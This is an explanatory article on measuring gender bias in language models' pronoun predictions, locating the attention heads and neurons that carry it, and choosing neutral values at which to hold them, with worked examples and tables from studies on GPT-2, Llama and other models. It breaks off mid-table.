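# Reducing gender bias in language models by setting internal components to neutral values, and the cost to general performance

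## Gender bias in a language model's next-word predictions

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is in a text. It has a gender bias if gender stereotypes tend to shift those probabilities, so that a sentence about a nurse is more likely to continue with "she" and one about a doctor with "he". Developers can try to reduce the bias by changing the text the model learns from, the instructions it receives, or its internal components. Some of these components carry gender information from the input to the output. Some researchers have tried to find them and hold them at a neutral value, which is a fixed value intended to carry no information about gender. Others change the components' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and keeps afterwards.

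### The ratio of "he" to "she"

A simple way to put a number on the bias comes from Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the prompt "The nurse said that". "He" had a probability of about 3.1% as the next word, and "she" about 22.4%. Their measure divides the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it:

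ratio = p("he") / p("she") = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

For a doctor, the fraction is inverted, with the probability of "she" over that of "he", because the stereotype favours "he". A ratio below 1 means the prediction leans towards the stereotype, and a ratio above 1 means it leans against it. At exactly 1 the two pronouns are equally likely, and Vig and colleagues call a model with this ratio perfectly unbiased.

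The ratio leaves out most of what the model predicts. After "The nurse said that", about three quarters of the probability goes to words other than "he" and "she". The ratio would be 1 whether both pronouns had 13% or a hundredth of a percent. An edit that badly damages the model's ability to produce pronouns could therefore appear to remove the bias completely, so a bias score means little without a check on general performance, which is how well the model handles language and tasks unrelated to the bias.

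The target of 1 is also a choice about what counts as fair. Most nurses are women, so arguably an accurate model should lean towards "she". Vig and colleagues rely instead on counterfactual fairness, the principle that a sensitive attribute such as gender should not influence a model's predictions. Equal odds seem a defensible target for a sentence about one unnamed nurse with no other context. Papers in this field often don't state their choice of what counts as fair. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 gave no explicit definition of bias. Of those, 94 treated bias purely as a mathematical quantity, such as a score on a metric.

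The bias towards the stereotype comes from training. Vig and colleagues measured how much the ratio changes when a plainly gendered word such as "man" replaces the profession. The average effect was about 112 in the smallest standard GPT-2, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights.

The pattern persists in models newer than GPT-2. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine such models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Walking past a shop is not evidence of gender, but stereotypically female places and activities in the background raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Chen and colleagues also measured next-word probabilities in four open models without chat training. The presence of a stereotyped concept moved the log-odds of female against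 male pronouns by an average of 0.66 in the stereotyped direction, which roughly doubles the odds if the logarithms are natural.

### Stereotypical and factual gender

"She" is also the likely next word in "The sister is nice, isn't", where it is correct because a sister is female by definition. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls this factual gender, the gender that is part of a word's meaning. Stereotypical gender is the gender people assume for a word like "nurse" or "pilot", and it can differ between cultures and change over time.

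A debiasing method should change the model's use of stereotypical gender and leave factual gender alone. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man" in their prompt, the probability of "he" rose to 31.5% and that of "she" fell to 2.4%, a ratio of about 13. Pushing that ratio down to 1 would make the model worse at English without removing any prejudice, since "The man said that she" is odd unless the text has already mentioned a woman. Ghosh and Wilson report another concern from the literature, that a model stripped of gender information may be of little use to people who study gender.

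Veloso and Schütze measured both kinds of prediction in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Each prompt pairs a subject with an expected pronoun, and the figures below show that pronoun's average probability before any editing.

| Subject of the sentence | Expected pronoun | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factually female (sister, queen) | she | 55% | 58% |
| Factually male (brother, king) | he | 66% | 68% |
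| Stereotypically female (nurse, receptionist) | she | 15% | 9% |
| Stereotypically male (plumber, pilot) | he | 55% | 36% |

In Llama, "he" is about as likely after a masculine stereotype as "she" is after a feminine meaning. "She" is much less likely after a feminine stereotype. This could reflect a general lean towards "he" in these models, but it is hard to be sure because the averages leave out the opposite pronoun.

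Factual gender is not always easy to distinguish from stereotypical gender. Veloso and Schütze count first names as factual, so that "Mary" calls for "she", but they concede that inferring gender from a name can be wrong. Vig and colleagues used crowdsourced ratings that scored each profession separately for how much its gender comes from definition ("actress") and how much from stereotype ("nurse"). Neither approach makes the two kinds of gender easy to separate inside a model, where they share many components.

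### How a transformer arrives at the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the editing methods rely on how a transformer builds up its prediction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in detail. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then gives each token a list of numbers called a hidden state, which contains 768 numbers in the smallest standard GPT-2. A series of layers revises the hidden state in turn. That model has 12 layers, and the largest GPT-2 has 48.

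Each layer makes two additions to a token's hidden state h:

h′ = h + output of the attention heads

h″ = h′ + output of the feed-forward network

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, commonly called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and changing model components, uses this term.

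An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for every token up to and including the current one, with the weights adding up to 1. It then transforms those tokens' hidden states, takes their weighted sum and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. Tokens influence each other only through attention heads. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token, which in the nurse prompt is "that", so the information from "nurse" that makes "she" likely has to reach "that" through these heads. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 144 of them.

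The feed-forward network works on each token separately. It consists of many neurons. Each neuron compares the hidden state with a learned pattern and passes the result through a non-linear function, which yields a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed list of output weights by this number, and the network adds up the results:

feed-forward output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

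where n₁ is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ its output weights. A neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing.

The word "neuron" has different meanings in different papers. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for these feed-forward activations and call other individual values "units" or "dimensions". Vig and colleagues use it for the entries of the hidden state itself. The difference matters when comparing results, because a feed-forward neuron makes one contribution to the running sum, while an entry of the hidden state holds part of the total from everything before it.

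After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The division cancels out of the pronoun ratio, which leaves

p("he") / p("she") = e^(score of "he" − score of "she")

A ratio of 0.14 therefore means that "she" scored about 2 points higher than "he". Because the final hidden state is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can also split each score into a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the last token's starting values. In principle, one could trace the 2 points to particular components and remove their contributions to bring the ratio to 1. This is harder in practice because models rescale the hidden state along the way, and changing one component also alters what every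 later layer computes from the running sum.

### Changing an activation while the model runs

An experimenter intervenes on an activation by running the model on a prompt, overwriting the number or list of numbers that a chosen component produces, and letting the later layers compute from the new value. Zhang and colleagues list the usual replacements as zero, the component's average activation, and its activation on a different input. The experimenter can also scale the activation up or down. The weights don't change, so the model returns to its old behaviour once the overwriting stops.

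In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, Ahsan and colleagues (2025) took a model that was writing about a patient and replaced its internal representation of that patient with one associated with men. The model then wrote "Mr." instead of "Ms.", and its answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no. Gender information inside a model can evidently affect decisions that have nothing to do with pronouns, which is a reason both to want control over it and to be careful.

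Gender bias can also be reduced by changing the training data, the prompt or the weights. Changing the data, for instance by balancing the sentences in which "he" and "she" occur, requires at least partly retraining the model. A prompt that asks for unbiased answers changes only the input, while editing the weights changes the model permanently. Zhang and colleagues rate targeted weight training as stronger than run-time intervention and less prone to side effects, partly because many such methods explicitly train the model to keep its other behaviour. However, it takes more resources and requires full access to the model's weights and gradients (the values used in training to determine which way to adjust each weight). Run-time intervention and weight editing can also be equivalent, since holding a feed-forward neuron at zero on every prompt has exactly the same effect as setting its output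 weights to zero once.

It may be possible to overwrite gender information inside a model without harming its other abilities, because the additive structure lets an experimenter alter one contribution and leave the others unchanged, at least within the same layer. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and Zhang and colleagues warn that suppressing such a neuron can cause unintended side effects or degrade general performance. The model's knowledge of factual gender is at particular risk because it is so closely related to the bias the edit is meant to remove.

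### Binary gender and English

Nearly all studies of this question treat gender as binary. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 151 dealt with gender, and 138 of those considered only male and female. Most of the 138 named this as a limitation, often attributing it to a lack of suitable datasets. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) cites a separate survey of 176 articles, over 93% of which treated gender as binary.

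A ratio of "he" to "she" leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Vig and colleagues tried to address this by also measuring the singular "they", with "person" as the neutral counterpart of "man" and "woman". In a small version of GPT-2, the probability of "they" after prompts of the form "The X said that" never exceeded 4.2%, whereas the probability of "he" reached as much as 31.8%. The experiment also could not separate the singular "they" from the plural, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", where "they" may mean other people.

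The other limit is that most datasets for measuring bias come from English and depend on its gendered pronouns, according to *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a study of machine translation and Basque. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) reviewed 106 papers on multilingual and non-English models and describe the difficulties of adapting such tests to other languages. Finnish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so test writers have to use names or words like "man" and "woman". In French, changing the gender of one word can change the endings of others, so the two sentences in a test pair can differ in much more than the pronoun. An edit that evens out a model's predictions of "he" and "she" in English has no direct counterpart in Finnish. Gamboa and colleagues found that research outside English mostly measures bias and rarely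 tests ways of reducing it, so it is mostly unknown whether such an edit would reduce other forms of gender bias in Finnish.

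## Finding the components that carry gender information

Before holding part of a model at a neutral value, researchers have to choose which part. Even the smallest standard GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and tens of thousands of feed-forward neurons, and most of them probably have little effect on the choice between "he" and "she". Researchers usually find the influential ones by replacing activations while the model runs and measuring how much the odds of the two pronouns change.

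### Swapping activations between two prompts

Vig and colleagues took their procedure from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how a cause produces its effect. They give the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin also affects the illness, so the drug affects the illness directly and also indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the cause is a change to the prompt, the outcome is the pronoun ratio, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

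For one component and the nurse prompt, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record the ratio of "he" to "she".
2. Change "nurse" to "man", run the model again, and record the new ratio and the component's activation.
3. Run "The nurse said that" once more, but overwrite the component's activation with the one from the "man" prompt.

If y is the ratio, the three effects are

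total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, with the component as for nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, with the component as for man) / y(nurse) − 1

with each averaged over many prompts. In the nurse example the ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The indirect effect is how much of a change the component can produce by itself. If swapping one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, its indirect effect would be 0.5. The direct effect comes from the opposite experiment, in which the prompt contains "man" but the component behaves as if it still contained "nurse".

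A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but an experimenter can rerun the same prompt as often as necessary. The swap also has an advantage over setting a component to zero. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that activations are seldom zero, so zeroing one can push the model into a state it never reaches on real text. Any resulting damage may have little to do with the component's normal role. A swapped activation comes from a real sentence, although its combination with the rest of the nurse prompt is still artificial.

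### A few heads and neurons account for most of the effect

The GPT-2 results date from 2020 and the models are very small by current standards, but later work on locating gender bias still uses the same prompts and ratio.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used Winobias, a set of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. Here the ratio compares the probabilities of these two continuations, the prompt changes from "she" to "he", and the swap replaces a head's attention weights.

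In GPT-2 small, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as swapping all of them. The first six of the ten were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the model. Most other heads contributed little, and many reduced the effect. Of the three most influential heads, one attended to the stereotyped occupation, another to the words just after it, and the third to the other occupation.

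However, the effect these heads account for is small. In GPT-2 small, the total effect on Winobias was 0.25, even after Vig and colleagues removed the sentences with negative or weak effects, which left 87 of 160. On all 160 sentences, it was 0.115.

The neuron experiment used the Professions dataset, which also gave the average effect of about 112 in GPT-2 small. Its prompts, such as "The nurse said that", were built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The neurons are the hidden-state entries at the profession word. Swapping about 4% of them matched the effect of swapping them all, and 57% of that 4% were in layers 0 and 1. Layer 0 holds the word's starting values, before any attention head has acted. Their large effect isn't surprising, because swapping enough of them amounts to replacing the word "nurse" with "man". That replacement also removes the occupation, so a large indirect effect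 in layer 0 may reflect more than gender.

### Why single effects don't add up

In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of neurons measured one at a time summed to 4.0, but swapping all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. The joint effect has to equal the total effect, because replacing every neuron's value at the profession word is the same as replacing the word itself. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects. Attention heads seemed to work more independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model.

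Part of this contrast may come from using a ratio, because adding a fixed amount to the difference between the two pronouns' scores multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor. Suppose ten components together raise the ratio from 0.14 to 13.1, and each adds the same amount to the score difference. Each alone would multiply the ratio by about 1.57, an indirect effect of 0.57. The ten effects would sum to 5.7, compared with a joint effect of 92.6, even though no component influences any other. With a total effect of only 0.25, the same calculation gives a sum of about 0.23, which is close to additive. The neurons may well interact, but the comparison of 4.0 with 112.3 is weak evidence that they do.

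Adding up the separate effects of components can also overstate their combined effect. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026), a study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model, gives the example of a component u that affects the output only through a later component v. If swapping either one alone moves the output by 1, the separate effects sum to 2. But swapping both still moves the output by only 1, because the new value of v overwrites whatever arrives from u. This double counting is likely whenever a search covers several layers, because the hidden state at one layer feeds into the next. Asiaee therefore uses single-component scores only to rank candidates, and measures the effect of each resulting set directly.

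### Choosing a set of components

Testing every possible set of components is impractical because there are about 770 trillion ways to choose just 10 heads from 144. Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts. Top-k selection measures each component once and takes the k with the largest effects, which ignores any interaction between them. Greedy selection starts with the strongest component, tests each remaining one together with those already chosen, adds the best, and repeats. Choosing 10 heads from 144 takes 1,395 tests with greedy selection and 144 with top-k, each over the whole dataset.

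#### Learned masks

A faster approach gives every component a dial between 0 and 1 and lets an optimiser turn all the dials at once. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did this for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The altered hidden state is

new h = (1 − m) × h + m × b

where m is the mask, with one entry per unit, and b holds the replacement values. The optimiser learns both. It looks for a mask and values that reverse the model's preferred pronoun, subject to a limit on the number of units it may change. On average, 5.7 of the model's 1,300 units were enough to reverse the pronoun in 95.8% of the gender examples, with a single change at the profession word.

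De Cao and colleagues also added a penalty for altering the model's other predictions, which most searches of this kind lack. When they changed the units at a single word, the penalty reduced the average divergence between the old and new output distributions from 0.011 to 0.009, so the disturbance was small even without it. When they changed the units at every word, the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.104 to 0.075.

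In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to attention heads in GPT-2 small and called their version DiffMask+. It uses one mask for the whole dataset. The replacement activations come from the matching "man" or "woman" prompt, as in the original swap. They trained the mask to change the pronoun prediction as much as possible while selecting few heads and keeping the overall output distribution close to the original.

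In June 2026, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, published a faster mask search and compared it with the older shortcuts. Their optimiser minimises

1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ × (sum of the mask entries) + λ₂ × (sum of m(1 − m))

The first term falls as the joint effect on the ratio grows. The second penalises large sets. The third is largest when an entry is 0.5 and is zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each component towards being fully in or out of the set. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ increase during the search, which lets the optimiser explore many combinations before settling on one. The search stops once the number of entries above a threshold, usually 0.5, falls to the number the user wants.

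The table gives the results for the 384 attention heads of GPT-2 medium on Winogender, a dataset similar to Winobias.

| Method | Joint effect of the chosen 10% of heads | Run time of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 7 minutes |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 3 minutes |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 357 minutes |
| Learned mask | 0.203 | 1.6 minutes |

Top-k does reasonably well here, but it can fail badly in newer models. In Llama-3.2-1B on Winobias, the top 10% of heads had a joint effect of 0.279, less than the 0.322 of the best random set, while the learned mask reached 0.752. In Qwen3-1.7B, top-k and the learned mask were almost equal, at 0.089 and 0.090. It is hard to know in advance whether top-k will work for a given model, so relying only on a ranking of heads by their individual effects seems risky.

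#### Circuits

Circuit discovery looks for important connections between components rather than important components. The search starts with the full network of connections and swaps the activation passing along each one. It removes a connection if the swap barely changes the pronoun prediction, and the connections that remain form the circuit. Chintam and colleagues ran an automated version, ACDC, on GPT-2 small and found that it needed much more computation than their mask.

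Edge attribution patching requires less computation because it estimates the effect of each swap from gradients. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) used it on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2, and reported that gender bias lies mostly in certain connections and layers. This supports the earlier finding that relatively few components matter, including in Llama-2, which is considerably larger than any GPT-2 model.

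#### Integrated gradients

Neither masks nor circuits are necessary if the plan is simply to set neurons to zero. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, scored feed-forward neurons with a method called integrated gap gradients. The model fills the blank in a sentence such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", and the gap is the probability of "Women" minus that of "Men". For a neuron with normal activation w, the score is

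score = (w / m) × sum over k = 1 … m of the slope of the gap at activation (k / m) × w

The calculation raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation in m small steps and adds up the changes in the gap. With enough steps, the total is the gap at the normal activation minus the gap at zero. If a neuron has a high score, then setting that neuron alone to zero would shrink the gap considerably.

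The alternative in the same study, activation probability entropy, measures how often each neuron is active on neutral sentences and on different kinds of biased sentences, then selects neurons active mainly on one kind of biased text. Gamboa and colleagues separately zeroed the neurons selected by each method in three chat models and measured seven types of bias, including gender, with a question-answering test. Bias scores fell by 22% to 85% with the gradient method and by 1% to 20% with the entropy method.

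The gradient method has an advantage here because its score approximates the operation used in the test. The entropy method was also handicapped by its data. Its biased sentences came from a bias dataset and its neutral ones from Wikipedia, so some of the neurons it found may respond to writing style. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer scores that measure a neuron's effect on the output over scores that only measure when it is active. Zeroing the gradient-selected neurons also lowered accuracy on general knowledge tests by 1.5 to 10.3 percentage points, so those neurons weren't exclusively about bias.

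### The answer depends on the prompts

Chintam and colleagues applied top-k selection by indirect effect, ACDC and DiffMask+ to the same model and data. Five of the top 10 heads were common to all three methods. DiffMask+ differed most, with four heads that neither other method selected, possibly because only DiffMask+ is designed to limit changes to the rest of the output.

The more striking disagreement is with the earlier work by Vig and colleagues, who found heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, whereas all three methods found them mainly in the last layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset explains the difference, since they used the Professions prompts and the earlier head experiments used Winobias. This makes sense because gender information has to reach the last word in the Professions prompts, while a Winobias sentence already contains the pronoun and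 the model has to work out which occupation it refers to.

The two experiments also swapped different things, in addition to using different datasets. Vig and colleagues swapped attention weights, which affect only where a head gets its information. Chintam and colleagues swapped the head's whole output at the last word, which includes the information itself. A head that draws on the profession word, whatever the profession, would have almost no effect in the first experiment and could have a large one in the second. A cleaner comparison would make the same kind of swap on both datasets.

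The search method can also affect which parts of the model are selected. On the Professions prompts, Yan and colleagues found that top-k selection favoured feed-forward neurons in later layers of GPT-2 medium, while their mask chose more from the first layer. For attention heads on Winobias, their mask and greedy selection agreed fairly well in GPT-2 small. Of the heads chosen by either method, 64% were chosen by both, compared with 44% for the mask and top-k.

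The neurons selected also vary with the language of the prompts. Gamboa and colleagues selected the 500 highest-scoring neurons separately for English, Chinese, German and Filipino bias sentences. Any two languages shared only 6.6% to 30.6% of these neurons, depending on the model and the pair. English and Chinese shared the most, while pairs that included Filipino shared few. The sentences covered several types of bias, but the Filipino ones covered only gender and sexual orientation, so some of the difference may come from their content. Still, neurons found with English prompts may not carry gender bias in other languages.

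A list of "gender heads" or "gender neurons" therefore depends on the prompts, the type of swap and the search method used to find them. Someone who wants to reduce bias in general should probably search with varied sentences and check the result on sentences of a different form. Chintam and colleagues recommend something similar and warn that components found with template sentences may contribute to one form of gender bias but not another.

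### From locating a component to editing it

A swap shows that a component can change the output, but not that holding the component at a fixed value would remove the bias. In the nurse example, the replacement activation comes from a sentence about a man, and the search favors components that push the ratio furthest towards "he". The ideal ratio is 1, and a component that can push the ratio well past 1 might do almost nothing when set to an average value. Vig and colleagues also tried "person" as a replacement, which is closer to neutral. The replacement activation also differs from prompt to prompt, while a neutral value has to work for all of them.

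A component with a large indirect effect may also do other things. The usual search doesn't cover the model's other predictions, unless it includes a penalty like the one in DiffMask+. Because the swap introduces the factual gender of "man", the search will tend to find components that carry gender of any kind, including the gender the model needs for words like "sister". Vig and colleagues suggested that their analysis could show where and how to intervene against bias, but they didn't test this.

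The gap is even wider for methods that only look for gender information without changing the model. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained a separate classifier on the outputs of a model's attention heads to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing roughly 5% of the individual activations from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to chance.

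D'Souza then set the most informative activations to zero. On StereoSet, a test of racial, religious, professional and gender stereotypes, GPT-2 small's preference for the stereotypical sentence fell from 55.97% of cases to 55.85%, and Llama's fell from 58.22% to 57.68%. D'Souza attributes the small change to the many other components that carry the same information. The classifier was about 73% accurate on GPT-2 small even when given only the words' starting values, which every later layer can draw on.

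#### Hase and colleagues' test on facts

A component that affects the output may still not be the best place for an edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which is closely related to the swap. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the starting values of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. If much of it returns, those layers presumably carry the fact.

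Hase and colleagues then edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that changes some feed-forward weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Edits did not work better in layers where the tracing effect was large, although they should if tracing finds the right place to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13.

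ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a bias. Edit success varied more in these tests, but the tracing effect still explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variance. They suggest this is because information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but not where an edit would best change it.

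The experiments covered short English prompts about facts in two models. Editing a gender stereotype is different because the edit has to work for hundreds of professions at once and shouldn't replace one fixed answer with another. The result may not carry over to gender stereotypes, but anyone who assumes that the component with the largest indirect effect is the one to edit still needs evidence for that.

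#### Later work

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that the behaviour was located in the edited components. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and used a classifier to identify the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. These initial results suggested that the choice of heads mattered a great deal.

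Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads were often as good as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each as effective as training all the heads, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier results. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that a component was responsible for the behaviour, at least when the edit is found through sufficiently flexible optimisation.

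Asiaee separates the two questions formally. A small update performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning if swapping the chosen components reproduces the fine-tuned model's behaviour and if the trainable weights can produce those activations on their own. Locating components well helps only with the first condition. In experiments on Pythia-410M, a small open model, swapping five components recovered over 90% of the gain from fine-tuning on two of three subjects. The performance of small trainable additions still depended on more than their placement.

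Locating components can still help reduce gender bias. Chintam and colleagues found that retraining the located heads lowered one of their bias scores, while retraining random heads did not. Holding a component at a neutral value also gives an optimiser no way to compensate for a badly chosen location. This method resembles the fixed vector that failed in random heads more than the trained edits that succeeded there, so location probably matters more for neutral values than for retraining.

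## What counts as a neutral value

After choosing a component, researchers have to decide what value to hold it at. Any constant stops the component from passing on information about the prompt, because its activation is then the same after "nurse" as after "plumber". But later layers still compute with that constant, and it may push every prediction towards "he" or "she".

### Five candidates

The simplest choice is zero, which requires no data. Researchers call this zero ablation. It assumes that a component set to zero has no influence. A feed-forward neuron set to zero adds nothing to the running sum, but the later layers were trained with its usual contribution, so removing that contribution can still change the output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state.

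Zero is a more natural neutral value for a feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 than for an entry of the hidden state, which has no "off" position. The neuron passes its input through a function called GELU. Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass* that this function has its minimum at an input of about −0.75. The output there is only about −0.17, and strongly negative inputs give outputs near zero, so zero is close to the output of a neuron that isn't responding.

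Mean ablation holds the component at its average over a set of texts. It needs no gender labels, but it assumes that a typical activation carries no information about gender. If the texts mention more men than women, the average will tend to be nearer the male value. A component may also behave quite differently at a profession word than at "the" or a comma, so an average over all words may not reflect its behavior at the words where the edit is applied.

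The midpoint setting avoids the first of these problems by giving both genders equal weight:

midpoint = (male average + female average) / 2

One possible neutral value is the midpoint between a component's activations on male and female inputs. Calculating it requires inputs labelled by gender, ideally pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the midpoint as the neutral setting in a study of true and false statements, and computes it separately for each pair. A debiasing edit needs one value for all prompts, so it has to use the midpoint between the group averages. This method assumes that an activation halfway between the two groups produces an output halfway between "he" and "she", and that the rest of the model doesn't favour either gender.

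The neutral value can also be the component's activation on a neutral input, such as "The person said that". This requires a neutral version of every prompt, or an average over many such versions for a fixed value. It also assumes that the model treats "person" as genderless. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that writing neutral versions takes subjective judgement and that the method relies on the original and neutral prompts sharing nearly all their words.

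A value from a "man" prompt, as in the swaps used to locate components, is not neutral. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared neutral and non-neutral replacements in Qwen2.5-32B, on neurons important for language tasks. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from inputs that pointed to a different answer lowered accuracy by 19.6 points, while replacing them with average activations lowered it by 6.2. The larger drop is unsurprising, because activations from those inputs push the model toward a wrong answer.

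The last candidate is a learned constant, which an optimiser chooses using a dataset and a stated goal. The constant is only as neutral as that goal. De Cao and colleagues learned constants meant to reverse the pronoun their LSTM produced. In every run, the optimiser set one unit to +1.00 to produce "he" and −1.00 to produce "she", the two ends of the unit's range. With a different goal, the same procedure could look for a constant that makes the two pronouns equally likely.

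### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a neuron's activation a averages 2.0 on inputs about men, −1.0 on inputs about women and −0.4 on general text. Suppose also that, after "The doctor said that",

log-odds of "he" over "she" = 1.5a − 0.3

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the pronoun ratio, so zero means the two pronouns are equally likely. The 1.5a term comes from this neuron, and the −0.3 comes from the rest of the model. Positions in the table are on a scale adapted from Ahmad and colleagues, where +1 is the male average, −1 is the female average and 0 is the midpoint. The last column excludes all words except the two pronouns.

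| Setting | a | Position | Log-odds | Share of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male average | 2.0 | +1.00 | 2.70 | 94% |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 61% |
| Value that gives balance | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Zero | 0.0 | −0.33 | −0.30 | 43% |
| General average | −0.4 | −0.60 | −0.90 | 29% |
| Female average | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | 14% |

A neutral activation may not give a neutral output. Setting the activation to the midpoint between the male and female averages still gives "he" 61%. Zero comes closer to balance here, but only by luck, since a constant other than −0.3 could easily change which of the two is closer.

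An optimiser could find the value 0.2, but that value balances only prompts where the rest of the model contributes −0.3. If the rest contributes −1.2 after "nurse", balance needs a = 0.8, and holding the neuron at 0.2 leaves "he" at 29%. No single constant can balance both prompts, but a constant can remove this neuron's contribution to the difference between them.

The constant replaces the neuron's value for "the man" as well as for "the doctor". If no other component distinguishes the two subjects, setting the neuron to its midpoint lowers the share of "he" after "The man said that" from about 94% to 61%. A better constant can't fix this. The edit would have to depend on the word, or other components would have to supply the factual gender.

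The straight-line formula is a simplification, though probably an acceptable one between the two averages. Ahmad and colleagues varied the value of one or two influential neurons in four models, including Llama-3-8B, and measured how much later components contributed to a true-or-false verdict. The contributions changed roughly in a straight line between the two natural values, then levelled off beyond the opposite value.

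### Zero and the average can disagree

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, compared setting the same neurons to zero and to their average values. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that strongly affected the answer when set to zero. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, but setting them to their averages over other capital questions had almost no effect.

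This is because these neurons' activations barely changed from one question to the next. They had a median size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12. The model relied on this nearly constant contribution, but Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about any particular capital.

A gender experiment could go wrong in the same way. A neuron with the same activation after "nurse" and "plumber" doesn't distinguish between the two words, yet zeroing it could still shift the odds of "he" and "she". A better bias score after zeroing is therefore weak evidence that the neuron carried information about gender. It seems sensible to repeat any such edit by setting the neuron to its average activation instead of zero, which would leave a nearly constant neuron almost unchanged.

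Veloso and Schütze made this comparison for gender. They selected the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotypical gender predictions, and measured how the model divided its probability among the stereotypical answer, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

| Setting of the 50 neurons | Stereotypical | Opposite | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
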